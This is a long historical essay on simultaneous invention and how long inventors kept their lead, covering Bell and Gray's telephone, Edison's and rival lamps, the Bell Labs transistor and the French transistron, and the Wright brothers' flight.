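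Seth Shulman's book *The Telephone Gambit* (2008) revived the accusation and called the liquid transmitter the key to Bell's success. American Heritage replies that Bell's real breakthrough came on June 2, 1875, when he realised that the magneto method would work, and that he soon returned to that method after trying a liquid transmitter. Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy* similarly objects that Bell used the liquid transmitter only to confirm a theory he already had.

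Bell very probably reached the principle independently, but it is much less certain that he would have tried a needle in liquid that March without hearing about Gray's caveat. The two inventions are therefore most alike where the evidence of independence is weakest, as are Hall's and Dollond's lenses.

### What earlier inventors were missing

The goal dated back at least to 1854, when Charles Bourseul suggested in a Paris journal that a disk vibrating with the voice could make and break a circuit, and that a second disk could copy its movements. Philipp Reis, a German schoolmaster, built a device on this plan in 1861. He also correctly stated that a telephone had to reproduce vibrations with the same curve as the original sound.

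Reis's telephone could transmit a tune but not a conversation. A circuit that opens and closes 200 times a second reproduces the pitch of a note, but it loses the differences in loudness and wave shape that distinguish one vowel from another. The Supreme Court found that Reis and those who wrote about his work had blamed this failure on the imperfect mechanism, and that nobody seemed to have considered using a different kind of current.

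The Court was explaining why Bell deserved a patent, so it had a reason to make Reis look far behind. The Museum of Technology's *The Telephone, A Brief History and Who Invented It* reports that Reis's device could produce sound when the British company STC tested it in 1947. If the device's contacts stay touching, changes in the pressure between them vary the resistance, and the device works on Bell's principle. The Court itself said that Philip Van der Weyde, who had copied Reis, got a Reis instrument to transmit speech after Bell had shown how.

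So the last missing component was knowledge. Reis's instruments had been on sale since the 1860s, but nobody knew how to use them for speech. This is a problem for the foresight argument, because specialists asked in 1870 what the telephone still needed would probably have said better workmanship.

They might also have heard that it wasn't worth the trouble. After Gray demonstrated musical tones on a wire in 1874, a Western Union official told the *New York Times* that telegraph operators would eventually talk to each other. But the leading trade journal, *The Telegrapher*, said Reis's telephone had no direct practical use, and one of Gray's own patent attorneys called it a toy.

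Antonio Meucci, an Italian inventor living on Staten Island, filed a caveat for a speaking telegraph in 1871 and later let it lapse. He may have built working devices at home. But the caveat doesn't explain how to turn sound into a varying current, so it is weak evidence that Meucci had found what Reis lacked.

### How the courts defined Bell's invention

Beauchamp (2010), in *Who Invented the Telephone?*, describes an argument between Bell and his lawyer, Chauncey Smith, just before the first telephone trial in January 1879. Bell wanted to emphasise his first four claims, which covered ways of producing and using the undulatory current. Smith insisted on emphasising the fifth, which covered transmitting sounds. Smith got his way, which surprised the other side, because they had prepared to show that undulatory currents were not new.

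American courts later read the fifth claim very broadly. Amos Dolbear built a telephone that had no magnet and used the changing electrical attraction between two plates. As Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market* recounts, Dolbear conceded that Bell had been first but argued that the patent did not cover a machine that worked differently. In 1883 a federal court ruled that the patent covered any machine that carried speech by varying a current. The court thus treated the two telephones as one invention, though an engineer would have called them different devices. Britain's leading electrical journal called this reading "preposterous".

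The Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in the *Telephone Cases* of 1888. The Court accepted that Bell had not sent clearly intelligible speech before he applied, but held that he didn't need to, because he had described the process well enough for a skilled mechanic to build a working telephone. Several witnesses testified that instruments built from the patent worked. The Court also held that Bell owned the process whether a telephone used the magneto method or variable resistance. This mattered because variable-resistance telephones worked better and Bell had no patent on any particular one.

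The Supreme Court ruled for Bell by one vote, four to three. The dissenters believed that Daniel Drawbaugh, a poor mechanic from near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had made a telephone before Bell.

### How long Bell's lead lasted

Western Union, the dominant telegraph company and Bell's most dangerous rival, had gone into telephones with inventions by Gray and Edison. The Bell company sued in September 1878, and the case had filled 1,200 printed pages when the two sides settled late in 1879. Western Union handed over its telephone business and agreed to stay out, in return for a fifth of the Bell company's income from renting telephones over the next 17 years. Such a large payment to a defeated rival suggests that Bell's side saw a real chance of losing.

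The Bell company then had a legal monopoly until its two main patents expired, in March 1893 and January 1894. Thousands of independent telephone companies soon appeared, many in small towns and rural areas that Bell had neglected. By 1907 they had nearly half of the roughly six million telephones in the United States. Bell's successor, AT&T, later recovered its dominance, partly by buying independents and controlling the long-distance lines. It remained one of the most powerful American companies until the late twentieth century.

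The telephone is the strongest counterexample to the argument that simultaneous invention leaves no one with a lead. Bell and Gray filed at the Patent Office on the same day, yet Bell's company then had about 14 years with almost no lawful competition at home. That lead depended on Gray's decision not to contest the patent, Smith's choice of claim, the settlement, and eventually a one-vote margin in the Supreme Court. The few hours between the filings didn't produce it, because Gray could still have contested the patent under the first-to-invent rule.

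The independents' rapid growth after 1894 suggests that the technology was fairly easy to match. The no-lead argument was therefore right that rivals would soon be able to make what Bell made, but it rested on the false assumption that they would be allowed to sell it.

### Four electric lamps

In an incandescent lamp, an electric current heats a thin conductor until it glows. Carbon can get very hot without melting, but it burns up in air, so a carbon lamp needs a bulb that keeps the air out. Inventors had been trying combinations of carbon and glass since at least 1845. Four groups followed within a short time of one another at the end of the 1870s.

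| | Date | Glowing part | Bulb | Hours of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Sawyer and Albon Man, New York | 1878 | short, thick piece of carbon with low resistance | glass globe with a stopper, filled with nitrogen | often only a few |
| Joseph Swan, Newcastle | winter of 1878–79 | carbon rod with low resistance; thin carbon thread from 1880 | sealed glass with the air pumped out | very few for the early rod lamps |
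| Thomas Edison, New Jersey | October 1879 | very thin carbon thread with high resistance; bamboo from 1880 | one piece of sealed glass with a nearly perfect vacuum | about 14 at first, about 1,000 later |
| Hiram Maxim, New York | 1880 | carbonised paper | sealed glass with the air pumped out | uncertain |

Edison differed from the others most clearly in making the carbon thin, which gave his lamp a high resistance. Suppose two lamps each use 100 watts, one with a resistance of 100 ohms and the other with a resistance of one ohm. Power equals the square of the current times the resistance, so the first lamp needs one amp and the second needs ten. The heat produced by a poor connection between the carbon and the wire also rises with the square of the current, so the same connection produces a hundred times as much heat in the second lamp. High resistance also made it practical to connect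 many lamps side by side, so that each could be switched separately.

A thin carbon thread is fragile, and even a little air destroys it quickly, so it needed a much better vacuum than a thick rod did and a bulb that could hold that vacuum for months. Edison made the bulb from a single piece of glass and melted the glass around the wires that passed through it. The thin thread and the sealed bulb were useful mainly together.

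*Inventing-around Edison's incandescent lamp patent* (Katznelson and Howells, 2012) shows that other specialists failed to see the need for high resistance even after Edison had published the idea. Sawyer kept insisting that resistance should be as low as possible. In the two years after Edison received his patent, several rivals applied for patents on ways to renew worn carbon rods or hold them in place, problems that mostly affected thick carbon. Maxim patented a way of fixing carbon filaments to their wires with nuts and screws.

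### Lemley against Howells and Katznelson

Lemley treats Edison's bamboo filament as one in a long series of small improvements, in this case to Sawyer and Man's lamp. In Lemley's view, Edison was best at manufacturing and selling the lamp. Lemley adds that other inventors soon found better filaments than bamboo.

The management scholar John Howells and the engineer Ron Katznelson replied in 2011 that Lemley gets Edison's invention wrong. They point out that Sawyer and Man lost the 1895 Supreme Court case that Lemley cites for their role, and that Sawyer and Man's lamps lasted only a few hours, while Edison's lasted a hundred times as long. They conclude that nobody else was a candidate for making the same invention at the same time.

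In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley (2011) objected that Howells and Katznelson had examined only four of the 33 inventions in his article, had not challenged its account of the telephone and had ignored Swan. He wrote that the article had argued that Edison built on other people's work and often had rivals, not that Edison contributed nothing. Howells and Katznelson replied again in IPWatchdog (2011), saying that this was a retreat from simultaneous invention to "sequential improvement", a phrase absent from the original article. They also complained that Lemley's proposals would deny patents to people who arrive late but supply "the key missing ingredient that unlocks an entire field".

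Howells and Katznelson are right about Sawyer and Man. *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016), a post on the patent-law blog IPBiz, quotes the 1895 opinion, which records an admission that the Sawyer and Man lamp never succeeded commercially and lacked the high resistance of Edison's. Edison did use bamboo, but Lemley's description leaves out the thin filament and the vacuum, which made the choice of material worth arguing about. The same post notes, though, that the Court never explicitly decided who was first. It rejected Sawyer and Man's main claims as too vague.

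The hundredfold difference in lamp life also greatly overstates Edison's initial lead. His first successful carbon-thread lamp, in October 1879, burned for about 14 hours, and the 1,000-hour lamps came after more development, including the switch to bamboo. His design did, however, have far more room to improve.

The law professor Lea Shaver, whom the IPBiz post also quotes, sides with Lemley and argues that patent claims and court opinions are poor evidence of who did what, because Edison shaped the story of the invention with litigation in mind. That warning is fair and applies to Bell too, but a lamp's resistance and the number of hours it burns are physical facts. IPBiz's *Does the "Myth of the Sole Inventor" have a true sense* (2016) points out that Shaver doesn't name anyone besides Edison who was working on high-resistance filaments and parallel circuits in 1879.

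Swan is the harder case, and Howells and Katznelson should have dealt with him. He had carbon glowing in an evacuated bulb several months before Edison did, and there is no good reason to doubt that he did this independently. But his early lamps used a low-resistance carbon rod, and he adopted a thin thread only in 1880, after newspapers had reported Edison's success. If hearing of a rival's success rules out independence, Swan's second lamp can't show that two people separately found the thin filament.

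### What Edison's lead was worth

In Britain, Edison and Swan merged their companies in 1883. Lemley says Swan sued Edison and won, but the more usual account is that they merged to avoid a trial. The combined company, known as Ediswan, also bought the British patent for Sawyer and Man's "flashing" process, which improved a filament by heating it in hydrocarbon vapour to coat it with carbon.

Sawyer and Man had failed to make a durable lamp, but the makers of durable lamps needed their flashing process, and the patent on it turned out to be extremely valuable. In an 1888 case the High Court upheld the flashing patent but ruled that Edison's own patent was invalid. An appeal court reversed the ruling on Edison's patent the next year. In 1892 the editor of a British electrical magazine wrote that no infringer had been able to get round the flashing patent, and that one of Swan's patents would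 keep competitors out until 1894. In the United States, Edison's company couldn't use flashing until a rival's patent expired in 1893.

Ediswan's strength came from owning what several rivals had invented. It may also have come from a lack of financially healthy competitors, since an 1882 law had made it hard for British lighting companies to raise money. Britain still had 14 lamp manufacturers in 1891.

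Edison received his American patent in January 1880, but for years it kept hardly any competitors out of the market. His company sued the United States Electric Lighting Company, which had sold Maxim's lamps, and won in July 1891 and again on appeal in October 1892. The patent expired in November 1894, so General Electric, which had absorbed Edison's company, could fully enforce it for only about two years.

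Even then, rivals found ways round Edison's patent. Its crucial claim covered a carbon filament in a bulb "made entirely of glass", with conductors passing through the glass and the air pumped out. Two days after the appeal ruling, Westinghouse announced a lamp with a separate stopper, which escaped the claim because its bulb wasn't a single piece of glass. Other designs failed. One lamp used films of silver instead of wires, but a court pointed out that Edison had claimed "conductors", which covers both. John Waring's company filled its lamps with bromine, but lost because it pumped the air out first.

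Historians disagree about how much the rulings helped GE. The economic historian Arthur Bright wrote that its share of the lamp market rose from a little under half to about three-quarters. Katznelson and Howells put the peak at about 52 percent in 1893 and attributed much of the increase to GE's merger with another manufacturer. They also found that the number of American lamp makers almost doubled while GE was enforcing the patent and that GE cut its price to 32½ cents by December 1893 as rivals undercut it.

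Katznelson and Howells were arguing that strong patents do no harm, so they had a stake in finding vigorous competition. But they support their estimate with sales figures, while Bright gives none. They also point out that different makers' lamps needed different sockets, so customers couldn't have switched to GE and back within a few years. Their lower figure is more convincing. That figure still gives GE about half the market, a substantial lead but much smaller than Bell's.

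The difference comes largely from what each inventor could patent. Bell's patent covered a process, so a rival who changed every part of the telephone still infringed. Edison's covered a combination of parts, so a rival could avoid infringing by replacing one of them.

### Broad and narrow definitions

If the telephone means any device that sends speech by varying a continuous current, Bell and Gray invented the same thing, probably independently. Each had recognised the missing principle before anyone had a working telephone. This supports the foresight argument, although most of the field hadn't recognised the principle. On this definition, the near-tie also left Bell with a long monopoly, because the courts defined the invention just as broadly.

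If "the telephone" means a particular transmitter, Bell's magneto transmitter and Gray's liquid one were different inventions. Bell also made a liquid transmitter close to Gray's, but he may have got the idea from Gray's patent caveat, and he soon abandoned it. The similarity is therefore weak evidence about foresight, and even weaker evidence about commercial leads, since Bell's company didn't build its business on the liquid transmitter.

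If the lamp is defined broadly, for example as "glowing carbon in a glass bulb", at least three people invented it independently within about two years, and more did counting from 1845. Someone in 1878 could reasonably have predicted that a useful electric lamp was coming. None of these inventors gained lasting control of the lamp in this broad sense, which fits the no-lead argument fairly well.

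If the lamp is defined narrowly, as a thin, high-resistance carbon filament in a sealed, nearly perfect vacuum, Edison seems to have been its only independent inventor. He had it in 1879, and there is no good evidence that anyone else reached it before hearing of his success. Sawyer, an expert who wanted the same result, was trying thicker carbon. Edison's patent on the narrow invention gave GE some protection, but Westinghouse got round it simply by closing its lamps with a stopper.

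## The transistor and the Paris transistron

The first transistors are a much clearer case of rivals building the same thing. A transistor is a small solid device in which a weak electrical signal controls a stronger current. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first one in December 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T. By the following June, two German physicists, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, apparently had their own device working in a house outside Paris. They later called it the transistron. In both devices, two metal points a fraction of a millimetre apart touched a sliver of germanium. Riordan (2005), in *How Europe Missed the Transistor*, calls them "almost identical".

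### A goal that many people shared

Telephone companies amplified long-distance calls with vacuum tubes, which were fragile, used a lot of power and ran hot. In the 1930s Bell Labs began looking for a replacement made from a *semiconductor*, a material that conducts electricity better than glass but worse than a metal. Lenfle and Petitgirard (2020) point out in *L'invention du transistor aux Bell Labs* that the researchers largely knew what the device should do, since it only had to replace the tube. But they didn't know the physics they needed to build it.

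Laws (2013), in *Who Invented the Transistor?*, describes several attempts at a solid-state amplifier that predate Bell's programme. The Russian engineer Oleg Losev got a zinc-oxide crystal to amplify signals in 1922–23. In 1926 Julius Lilienfeld applied for an American patent on a three-electrode amplifier made with copper sulfide, but there is no evidence that he ever built a working one. Oskar Heil patented a similar idea in 1934. In 1938 Robert Pohl and Rudolf Hilsch built a three-electrode crystal amplifier, but it worked only for signals of about one cycle per second, far too slow for speech.

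Lilienfeld and Heil both relied on what engineers now call the *field effect*. A metal plate sits close to a thin strip of semiconductor without touching it. A voltage on the plate changes the number of mobile charges in the strip, and therefore how much current the strip can carry, so a small signal on the plate should control a large current. William Shockley, who led the semiconductor group at Bell Labs, also pursued this method.

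### What radar contributed

None of these people had good enough material. Most experimenters in the 1930s used copper oxide or selenium, which were hard to control. The available germanium and silicon contained so many impurities that many physicists took them for metals. Bardeen (1956), in *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor*, says that one foreign atom in ten million makes a big difference to how well germanium conducts.

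Radar research during the Second World War solved this problem. Shorter radio waves can pick out smaller targets, but the tubes in early radar receivers couldn't handle the high frequencies of these waves. A sharp wire touching a crystal, as in the home-made radios of the 1920s, could handle them because the electrical action occurs in a microscopic region under the point. American teams therefore learned to purify the crystals. A group at Purdue University worked on germanium and one at Bell Labs on silicon. The purest germanium available soon after the war had about one impurity atom in a hundred million.

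Germany started its crash programme later. Its air force showed little interest in short-wave radar until February 1943, when a British bomber carrying a 9-centimetre radar set came down near Rotterdam. The Germans then recalled more than a thousand scientists, engineers and technicians from the front. Mataré worked on crystal detectors for the electronics company Telefunken, while Welker, working near Munich, learned to purify germanium.

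So both sides obtained the same prerequisite within a few years, and neither was trying to make an amplifier at the time. They also shared a theory of why current crosses a contact between a metal and a semiconductor more easily in one direction than in the other. Nevill Mott in England, Walter Schottky in Germany and Boris Davydov in the Soviet Union had independently worked out this explanation shortly before the war.

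### Bell's failed experiment

Early in 1945 Welker designed a field-effect amplifier much like the one Shockley proposed a few months later. Welker tested it in March and recorded "only small effects". Shockley and his colleagues at Bell did no better that spring, even though in some of their tests the predicted effect was more than a thousand times the smallest one they could have detected.

Part of the problem was that electrons moved poorly through the thin films the Bell group used. Bardeen thought the rest came from *surface states*, in which electrons get stuck at the semiconductor's surface and shield the inside from the field. The group decided to study surfaces, partly because the physics was interesting in itself.

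In November 1947 Bardeen and Brattain found that a conducting liquid on the surface could produce a field strong enough to get past the trapped electrons. This gave them amplification, but the liquid responded too slowly to be useful. They tried replacing it with a spot of gold on a block of germanium and a metal point right beside the gold. They meant to insulate the gold from the germanium, but the insulation failed, and they went ahead anyway.

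A positive voltage had reduced the current at the point when they used the liquid, but it increased the current when they used the gold. Bardeen and Brattain concluded that the gold was putting *holes* into the germanium. A hole is a place in the crystal where an electron is missing, and it moves like a positive charge. They estimated that contacts about 0.05 millimetres apart would give a useful gain in power, and they achieved that gain on December 16.

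Brinkman, Haggan and Troutman (1997), in *A History of the Invention of the Transistor*, call this "truly a discovery not an invention". The description fits the effect, since Bardeen says the transistor works on a principle "not anticipated at the start of the program", although Bell Labs had been looking for an amplifier all along.

### How two metal points amplify

The germanium contains many mobile electrons and few holes. The first metal point, the *emitter*, has a small positive voltage and injects holes. The second point, the *collector*, has a larger negative voltage. It repels the germanium's electrons, so little current normally flows there, but it attracts the holes. When the signal at the emitter gets stronger, more holes reach the collector and the current there rises. The points have to be close together so that holes can reach the collector before they meet electrons and disappear.

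The gain in power comes mostly from a difference in resistance. Current enters easily at the emitter, but the collector can drive a similar current through a much higher resistance, which delivers more power. The collector's power supply provides the extra energy. *The First French Germanium Semiconductors* (Adam and Burgess, 2011) gives the resistance of a 1953 transistron as 110 ohms on the input side and 5,500 ohms on the output side. If the signal current is the same on both sides, the output has 50 times the power of the input. The reported gain is about 40.

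### Mataré's faulty detector

Mataré came to the same arrangement while working on a different problem, noise in radar receivers. He used a "duo-diode", a pair of metal points on one crystal. The noise through one point added to the signal and the noise through the other subtracted from it, so the two could cancel. The points had to behave identically for this to work, so they had to be on the same tiny grain of crystal.

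In 1944 Mataré noticed that when the points on germanium were less than 0.1 millimetres apart, the voltage on one sometimes affected the current through the other. This "interference" was a defect in a noise canceller. He had no time to investigate it, and in January 1945 his group abandoned its laboratory as the Soviet army approached.

After the war Mataré and Welker took jobs in Paris with the Compagnie des Freins et Signaux Westinghouse, a maker of railway brakes and signals. The French post and telephone ministry, the PTT, was paying the company to develop germanium diodes. Once production was going well, Mataré went back to studying the interference and sometimes got amplification. He asked Welker for larger crystals, which were purer inside, and, according to Riordan, got consistent results in June 1948.

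Bunk's *How the First Transistor Worked* says that Mataré and Welker were trying to build an amplifier. Welker was certainly trying to in 1945, and Mataré may have been by 1948, but the patent application that Mataré's employer filed in May 1947 was for the noise-cancelling duo-diode. Adam and Burgess make the opposite mistake in saying that Bell's transistor also came from experiments on duo-diodes. Bardeen's account shows that it came from trying to get an electric field through a surface. Bell Labs wanted an amplifier that worked on another principle, while Mataré had originally wanted a better detector.

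### Whether the Paris device was independent

| Date | Bell Labs | Mataré and Welker |
|---|---|---|
| 1944 | | Mataré notices interference between two points |
| Spring 1945 | field-effect tests fail | Welker's field-effect test fails |
| May 23, 1947 | | French patent application for the duo-diode |
| December 16, 1947 | amplification with two contacts | |
| Early 1948 | keeps the invention secret | occasional amplification, as Mataré remembered it |
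| June 1948 | applies for patents on June 17 and 26; announces the transistor on June 30 | consistent amplification |
| August 13, 1948 | | French patent application for the transistron |

Bell's secrecy is good evidence that Mataré and Welker independently developed whatever they had before June 30. It is harder to establish what they had by then. They applied for their patent six weeks after Bell's announcement and four weeks after Bardeen and Brattain published the details. A laboratory that already made germanium diodes and had experience with pairs of point contacts could probably have copied the device in that time.

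In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Herbert F. Mataré* (2004), Mataré couldn't say whether he had first seen amplification at the end of 1947 or the beginning of 1948. His wartime notebooks no longer existed. Riordan, who conducted the interview, knew of no written record from late 1947 to mid-1948 except an undated manuscript by Welker. Riordan also warned in his notes on the transcript that Mataré was "constantly telescoping events in time". The interview therefore can't establish that Mataré saw amplification as early as Bardeen and Brattain, who had a dated record of their success.

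The duo-diode patent is much better evidence of independent invention. Mataré's employer applied for it almost seven months before Bell's success, and its drawings already show two point contacts on one crystal. The most striking similarity between the two designs therefore can't have been copied from Bell's transistor, although such close agreement is usually a reason to suspect copying, as with Hall's and Dollond's lenses.

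Welker's mistake also supports the view that the Paris invention was independent. In his manuscript, he attributed the amplification to the field effect, the principle he had tried in 1945. Someone who had learned of the device from Bell would probably have learned about the holes too. Mataré remembered disagreeing with Welker at the time, because a field should have lowered the current at the second point and the oscilloscope showed it rising. Bardeen and Brattain had followed the same clue, but no document from before July 1948 shows that Mataré had drawn the same conclusion.

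The August patent application mostly followed Welker's explanation, but Riordan thinks Bell's account probably influenced it. Mataré and Welker therefore probably made the device independently, but may have needed Bell's account to understand it.

Bell Labs had its own doubts about whether the Paris group had worked independently. Alan Holden, a researcher who visited the group in May 1949, wrote to Shockley that the question "would be hard to unravel". In a comment on Adam's *US Transistor & French Transistron* (2011), Mark Burgess noted that nobody in France had ever challenged Bell's priority and called for research in the French archives, where the original reports should be. A dated laboratory report from June 1948 could settle most of the argument.

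### What people could have foreseen

A well-informed engineer in 1940 could have predicted that somebody would eventually make a solid amplifier to replace the vacuum tube. AT&T wanted one, patents described one, and Pohl and Hilsch had shown that a crystal could amplify a signal, though very slowly.

The same engineer would probably have been wrong about how the first useful one would work. Bardeen mentions two suggestions from before the programme began: the field effect, and a control grid, like a vacuum tube's, inside the thin layer under a metal contact. Neither involved injecting holes. If asked in early 1945 what was missing, specialists might have said purer material or thinner films, but they couldn't have named surface states, because Bardeen had not yet proposed them as the reason for the failures.

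Two groups found the same effect without either having predicted it, which complicates the foresight argument. Once good germanium was available, anyone who put two metal points close enough together had a fair chance of seeing one affect the other. Bardeen says that the transistor might have come sooner if people had recognised how much of the current at a germanium contact consists of holes, so knowledge was at least part of what was missing, as with Reis's telephone.

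Lilienfeld's principle eventually worked. In 1959 Dawon Kahng, working in Martin Atalla's group at Bell Labs, built a successful field-effect transistor from layers of metal, oxide and silicon. Laws says that nearly all transistors made today are of this type. So the early forecasters were right about which design would dominate, but Kahng's device came 33 years after Lilienfeld's patent application, and a transistor that worked differently came first.

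### How Paris fell behind

In 1949 the French were not far behind Bell. Adam and Burgess report that the Paris company made 1,000 transistrons in the first half of the year, and that Bell had by then made about 3,700 of its first production model. The PTT announced the transistron on May 18 and planned to use it to amplify calls between Paris and Limoges.

The French devices may even have been better than Bell's. In September 1949, the highest usable frequency of Bell's transistors varied by a factor of 30 between units. Mataré's workers adjusted each pair of contact points under a microscope while checking its behaviour on an oscilloscope. Much of the praise for the transistrons comes from Mataré and the French press, but when Shockley and Brattain visited in 1950, Mataré demonstrated a telephone call to Algiers through transistron amplifiers.

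The PTT had approved a second contract in May 1949, worth seven million francs. At the exchange rates of the time, that was roughly what Bell would later charge for a single transistor licence. Riordan blames the loss of support on France's enthusiasm for nuclear research. Adam and Burgess give a more specific and probably more accurate explanation. The head of the PTT's research department wanted to limit the work to academic research on why the transistron's gain varied, while the company wanted a return on its money. After a stormy meeting in the first half of 1951, they ended the contract and the laboratory closed.

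Welker went to Siemens. Mataré helped found a German company, Intermetall, with money from a department-store owner. At the 1953 Düsseldorf radio fair, Intermetall showed a four-transistor radio, more than a year before Texas Instruments announced what it said was the first transistor radio. But the owner sold the firm to an American company that cut back on research, and Mataré left.

More money might not have saved the transistron, because Bell was already working on something better. Within weeks of Bardeen and Brattain's success, Shockley had thought of the *junction transistor*, which replaces the two delicate points with three layers inside a piece of germanium. The design depends on holes travelling through the body of the crystal, not just along its surface. John Shive, another Bell researcher, showed that holes can do this by making a transistor with its points on opposite faces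 of a thin slab.

Bell applied for a patent on the junction transistor four days before it announced the original point-contact transistor. It took until mid-1951 to make a junction transistor that worked well, but this was more reliable and easier to manufacture than any point-contact device. The PTT's engineers stayed with point contacts, and René Sueur, one of their leaders, seems to have accepted only in 1954 that the junction transistor would win.

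Bell had its first device about six months before the Paris group, but its lead in understanding how the device worked was probably larger. Shockley knew that the device depended on holes, so he could look for a better way to use them. Welker's field-effect explanation gave the Paris group no reason to look for a junction transistor.

### How Bell gave up the market

Bell Labs kept making important advances, but other companies built most of the new industry, partly by Bell's own choice. In January 1949 the US government had sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. AT&T's managers didn't want to draw attention to the company's power by charging high prices for the transistor. Some AT&T engineers also expected to learn from what other firms did with the transistor. According to Burgess (2011), the US military favoured secrecy because of the Korean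 War but agreed to let Bell license companies in NATO countries.

Bell began offering licences late in 1951, after the junction patent was granted. A licence required a $25,000 advance on royalties. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, give the royalty as 5 percent of the selling price, which Bell cut to 2 percent in 1953. At 5 percent, the advance covered royalties on the first $500,000 of sales. Bell charged no royalties on transistors for hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work for the deaf.

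Bell also taught its customers how to make transistors. In April 1952, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day course that included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. The course covered practical knowledge that patents leave out.

Nagler and colleagues compared later patents that cited Bell's transistor patents with those that cited similar patents from other companies. After the licensing began in 1952, citations to the transistor patents jumped, and young and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. The 1953 royalty cut had no further effect. The junction transistor had just become practical, which would have attracted inventors anyway, but the researchers found much the same result when they compared different fields building on the same patent.

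The government settled its lawsuit in 1956 with a *consent decree*, a court order that both sides accept. AT&T kept Western Electric, but had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. This released 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that other companies' inventions building on these patents rose by 17 percent over the next five years. For start-ups and individual inventors, the increase was 32 percent.

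The companies that gained most had no transistors in 1948. Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs in 1952. It made a silicon transistor in 1954, shortly after Bell Labs made the first one, and by the end of the decade it was the dominant seller of semiconductors. Sony, then a struggling young company, took a licence in 1953, and its pocket radio of 1957 sold more than 1.5 million units.

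Bell's experience fits the no-lead argument's conclusion better than its reasoning. The argument is that a close rival will catch up, but Bell's close rival, in Paris, dropped out. Bell lost the wider market to companies that had started years behind, after selling them the patents and teaching them the process. It is hard to know how long Bell could have held on if it had refused. In telephone equipment, where AT&T's operating companies bought from Western Electric, the decree produced no measurable increase in innovation by others, and Bell stayed dominant.

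## Powered flight: how the Wright brothers were first and lost the lead

No rival was ever as close to the Wright brothers as the Paris group was to Bell Labs. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, flew a powered aeroplane under control on December 17, 1903. Nobody else flew as far as they had that day until October 1907. Yet they had lost their lead by 1910, when French aeroplanes held the main records, and the American pilots who fought over France in 1918 flew European designs.

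### Whether flight was a multiple

| Date | Who | Flight | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| October and December 1903 | Samuel Langley's team, Washington | none; two failed launches | none |
| December 17, 1903 | the Wrights, North Carolina | 260 m in 59 seconds | none |
| October 5, 1905 | the Wrights, Ohio | 39 km in under 40 minutes | about 30 circuits of a field |
| November 12, 1906 | Alberto Santos-Dumont, Paris | 220 m in about 21 seconds | none |
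| January 13, 1908 | Henri Farman, Paris | 1 km circuit in about a minute and a half | wide and flat |
| July 4, 1908 | Glenn Curtiss, New York State | about 1.6 km in under two minutes | slight |
| July 6, 1908 | Henri Farman, Paris | about 20 minutes | wide and flat |

Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, came closest to the Wrights in time. His team launched a full-sized machine from a houseboat on the Potomac on October 7 and December 8, 1903, and it fell into the river both times. After the first failure, Wilbur Wright wrote that it "seems to be our turn to throw now" in a letter to Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who corresponded with many of the people trying to fly. The two teams were ready to try within a few weeks of each other, but only the Wrights flew.

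In 1914 Curtiss rebuilt Langley's machine and briefly got it off the surface of a lake. The Smithsonian took this as proof that the machine could have flown in 1903. The test was poor evidence because Curtiss had altered the wings and bracing. He was also fighting the Wrights' patent in court and stood to gain from showing that someone else could have flown first.

Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, made the first public aeroplane flights in Europe. His best flight of 1906 came thirteen months after the Wrights had flown more than 170 times as far. Chanute judged in the Lilienthal Museum's *Navigating the Air* that Santos-Dumont was "hardly as far advanced" as the Wrights had been at the end of 1903. The Wrights' longest flight of that year covered 260 metres over the ground but about 800 metres through the air, because they flew into a wind of at least 20 miles an hour.

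As with the electric lamp, whether powered flight was invented more than once depends on the definition. If flight means getting a powered machine off the ground, several people managed it. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Europe Spreads Its Wings* mentions a 42-metre hop in 1906 by Jacob Ellehammer, a Dane whose machine was tethered to a pole, and short hops by the Romanian Trajan Vuia. If it means going where the pilot chooses and coming back, the Wrights did it in 1904 and nobody else did until 1908. Unlike the others, they could keep the aeroplane balanced and steer it through a turn, by twisting ("warping") the wings in opposite directions while moving the rudder. As far as the record shows, only the Wrights invented this kind of flight independently. Others might eventually have invented it without them, but by 1908 they had all had some access to the Wrights' work.

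### What later builders owed to the Wrights

The Wrights borrowed a good deal too. Lemley cites a historian's judgement that by 1899 people in the field already accepted fixed wings, a body and a tail as the normal design, though nobody had flown a powered machine with them. *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025) uses about 14,000 patents to track what inventors were working on. Inventors moved from balloons to fixed wings most sharply between 1903 and 1905, before the Wrights' success was widely known. This suggests that the field was heading towards the aeroplane, but not that anyone else was about to make one work.

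French experimenters were copying the Wrights' gliders before the Wrights had an engine. In 1902 Ferdinand Ferber, an army captain, built a crude version of the Wrights' 1901 glider. On April 2, 1903, Chanute described the Wrights' latest glider to the Aéro-Club in Paris. According to a report of the talk, translated in a note to his May 1910 letter to Wilbur Wright, the pilot warped one side of the wing and turned the rear rudder at the same time. Chanute published plans of the glider that August. By the end of January 1904, after newspapers had briefly reported the powered flights, people in France were building six Wright-type gliders, according to a biography on Dayton History Books.

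The copies flew badly. Chanute told Wilbur in April 1904 that Ferber had managed only nine metres, and that a pupil named Voisin had once hovered for just over five seconds. *The French Connection* attributes this to the French wanting an aeroplane that would keep itself level, which led them to treat the Wrights' controls as secondary. This is a problem for the foresight argument, because a Paris journal had printed the last missing component and the people searching hardest for it didn't recognise it.

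It is hard to say whether Santos-Dumont worked independently. He saw Chanute's gliders at St. Louis in 1904 and heard about the Wrights there. Alexander Graham Bell told a reporter that Santos-Dumont had borrowed the brothers' ideas. But many people in France thought the Wrights were lying. Ernest Archdeacon, a lawyer who financed French aviation, said in November 1907 that he doubted more and more that they had flown first. News of the Wrights' success was not much help to people who didn't believe it, so the French were probably more independent than their contacts with Chanute suggest.

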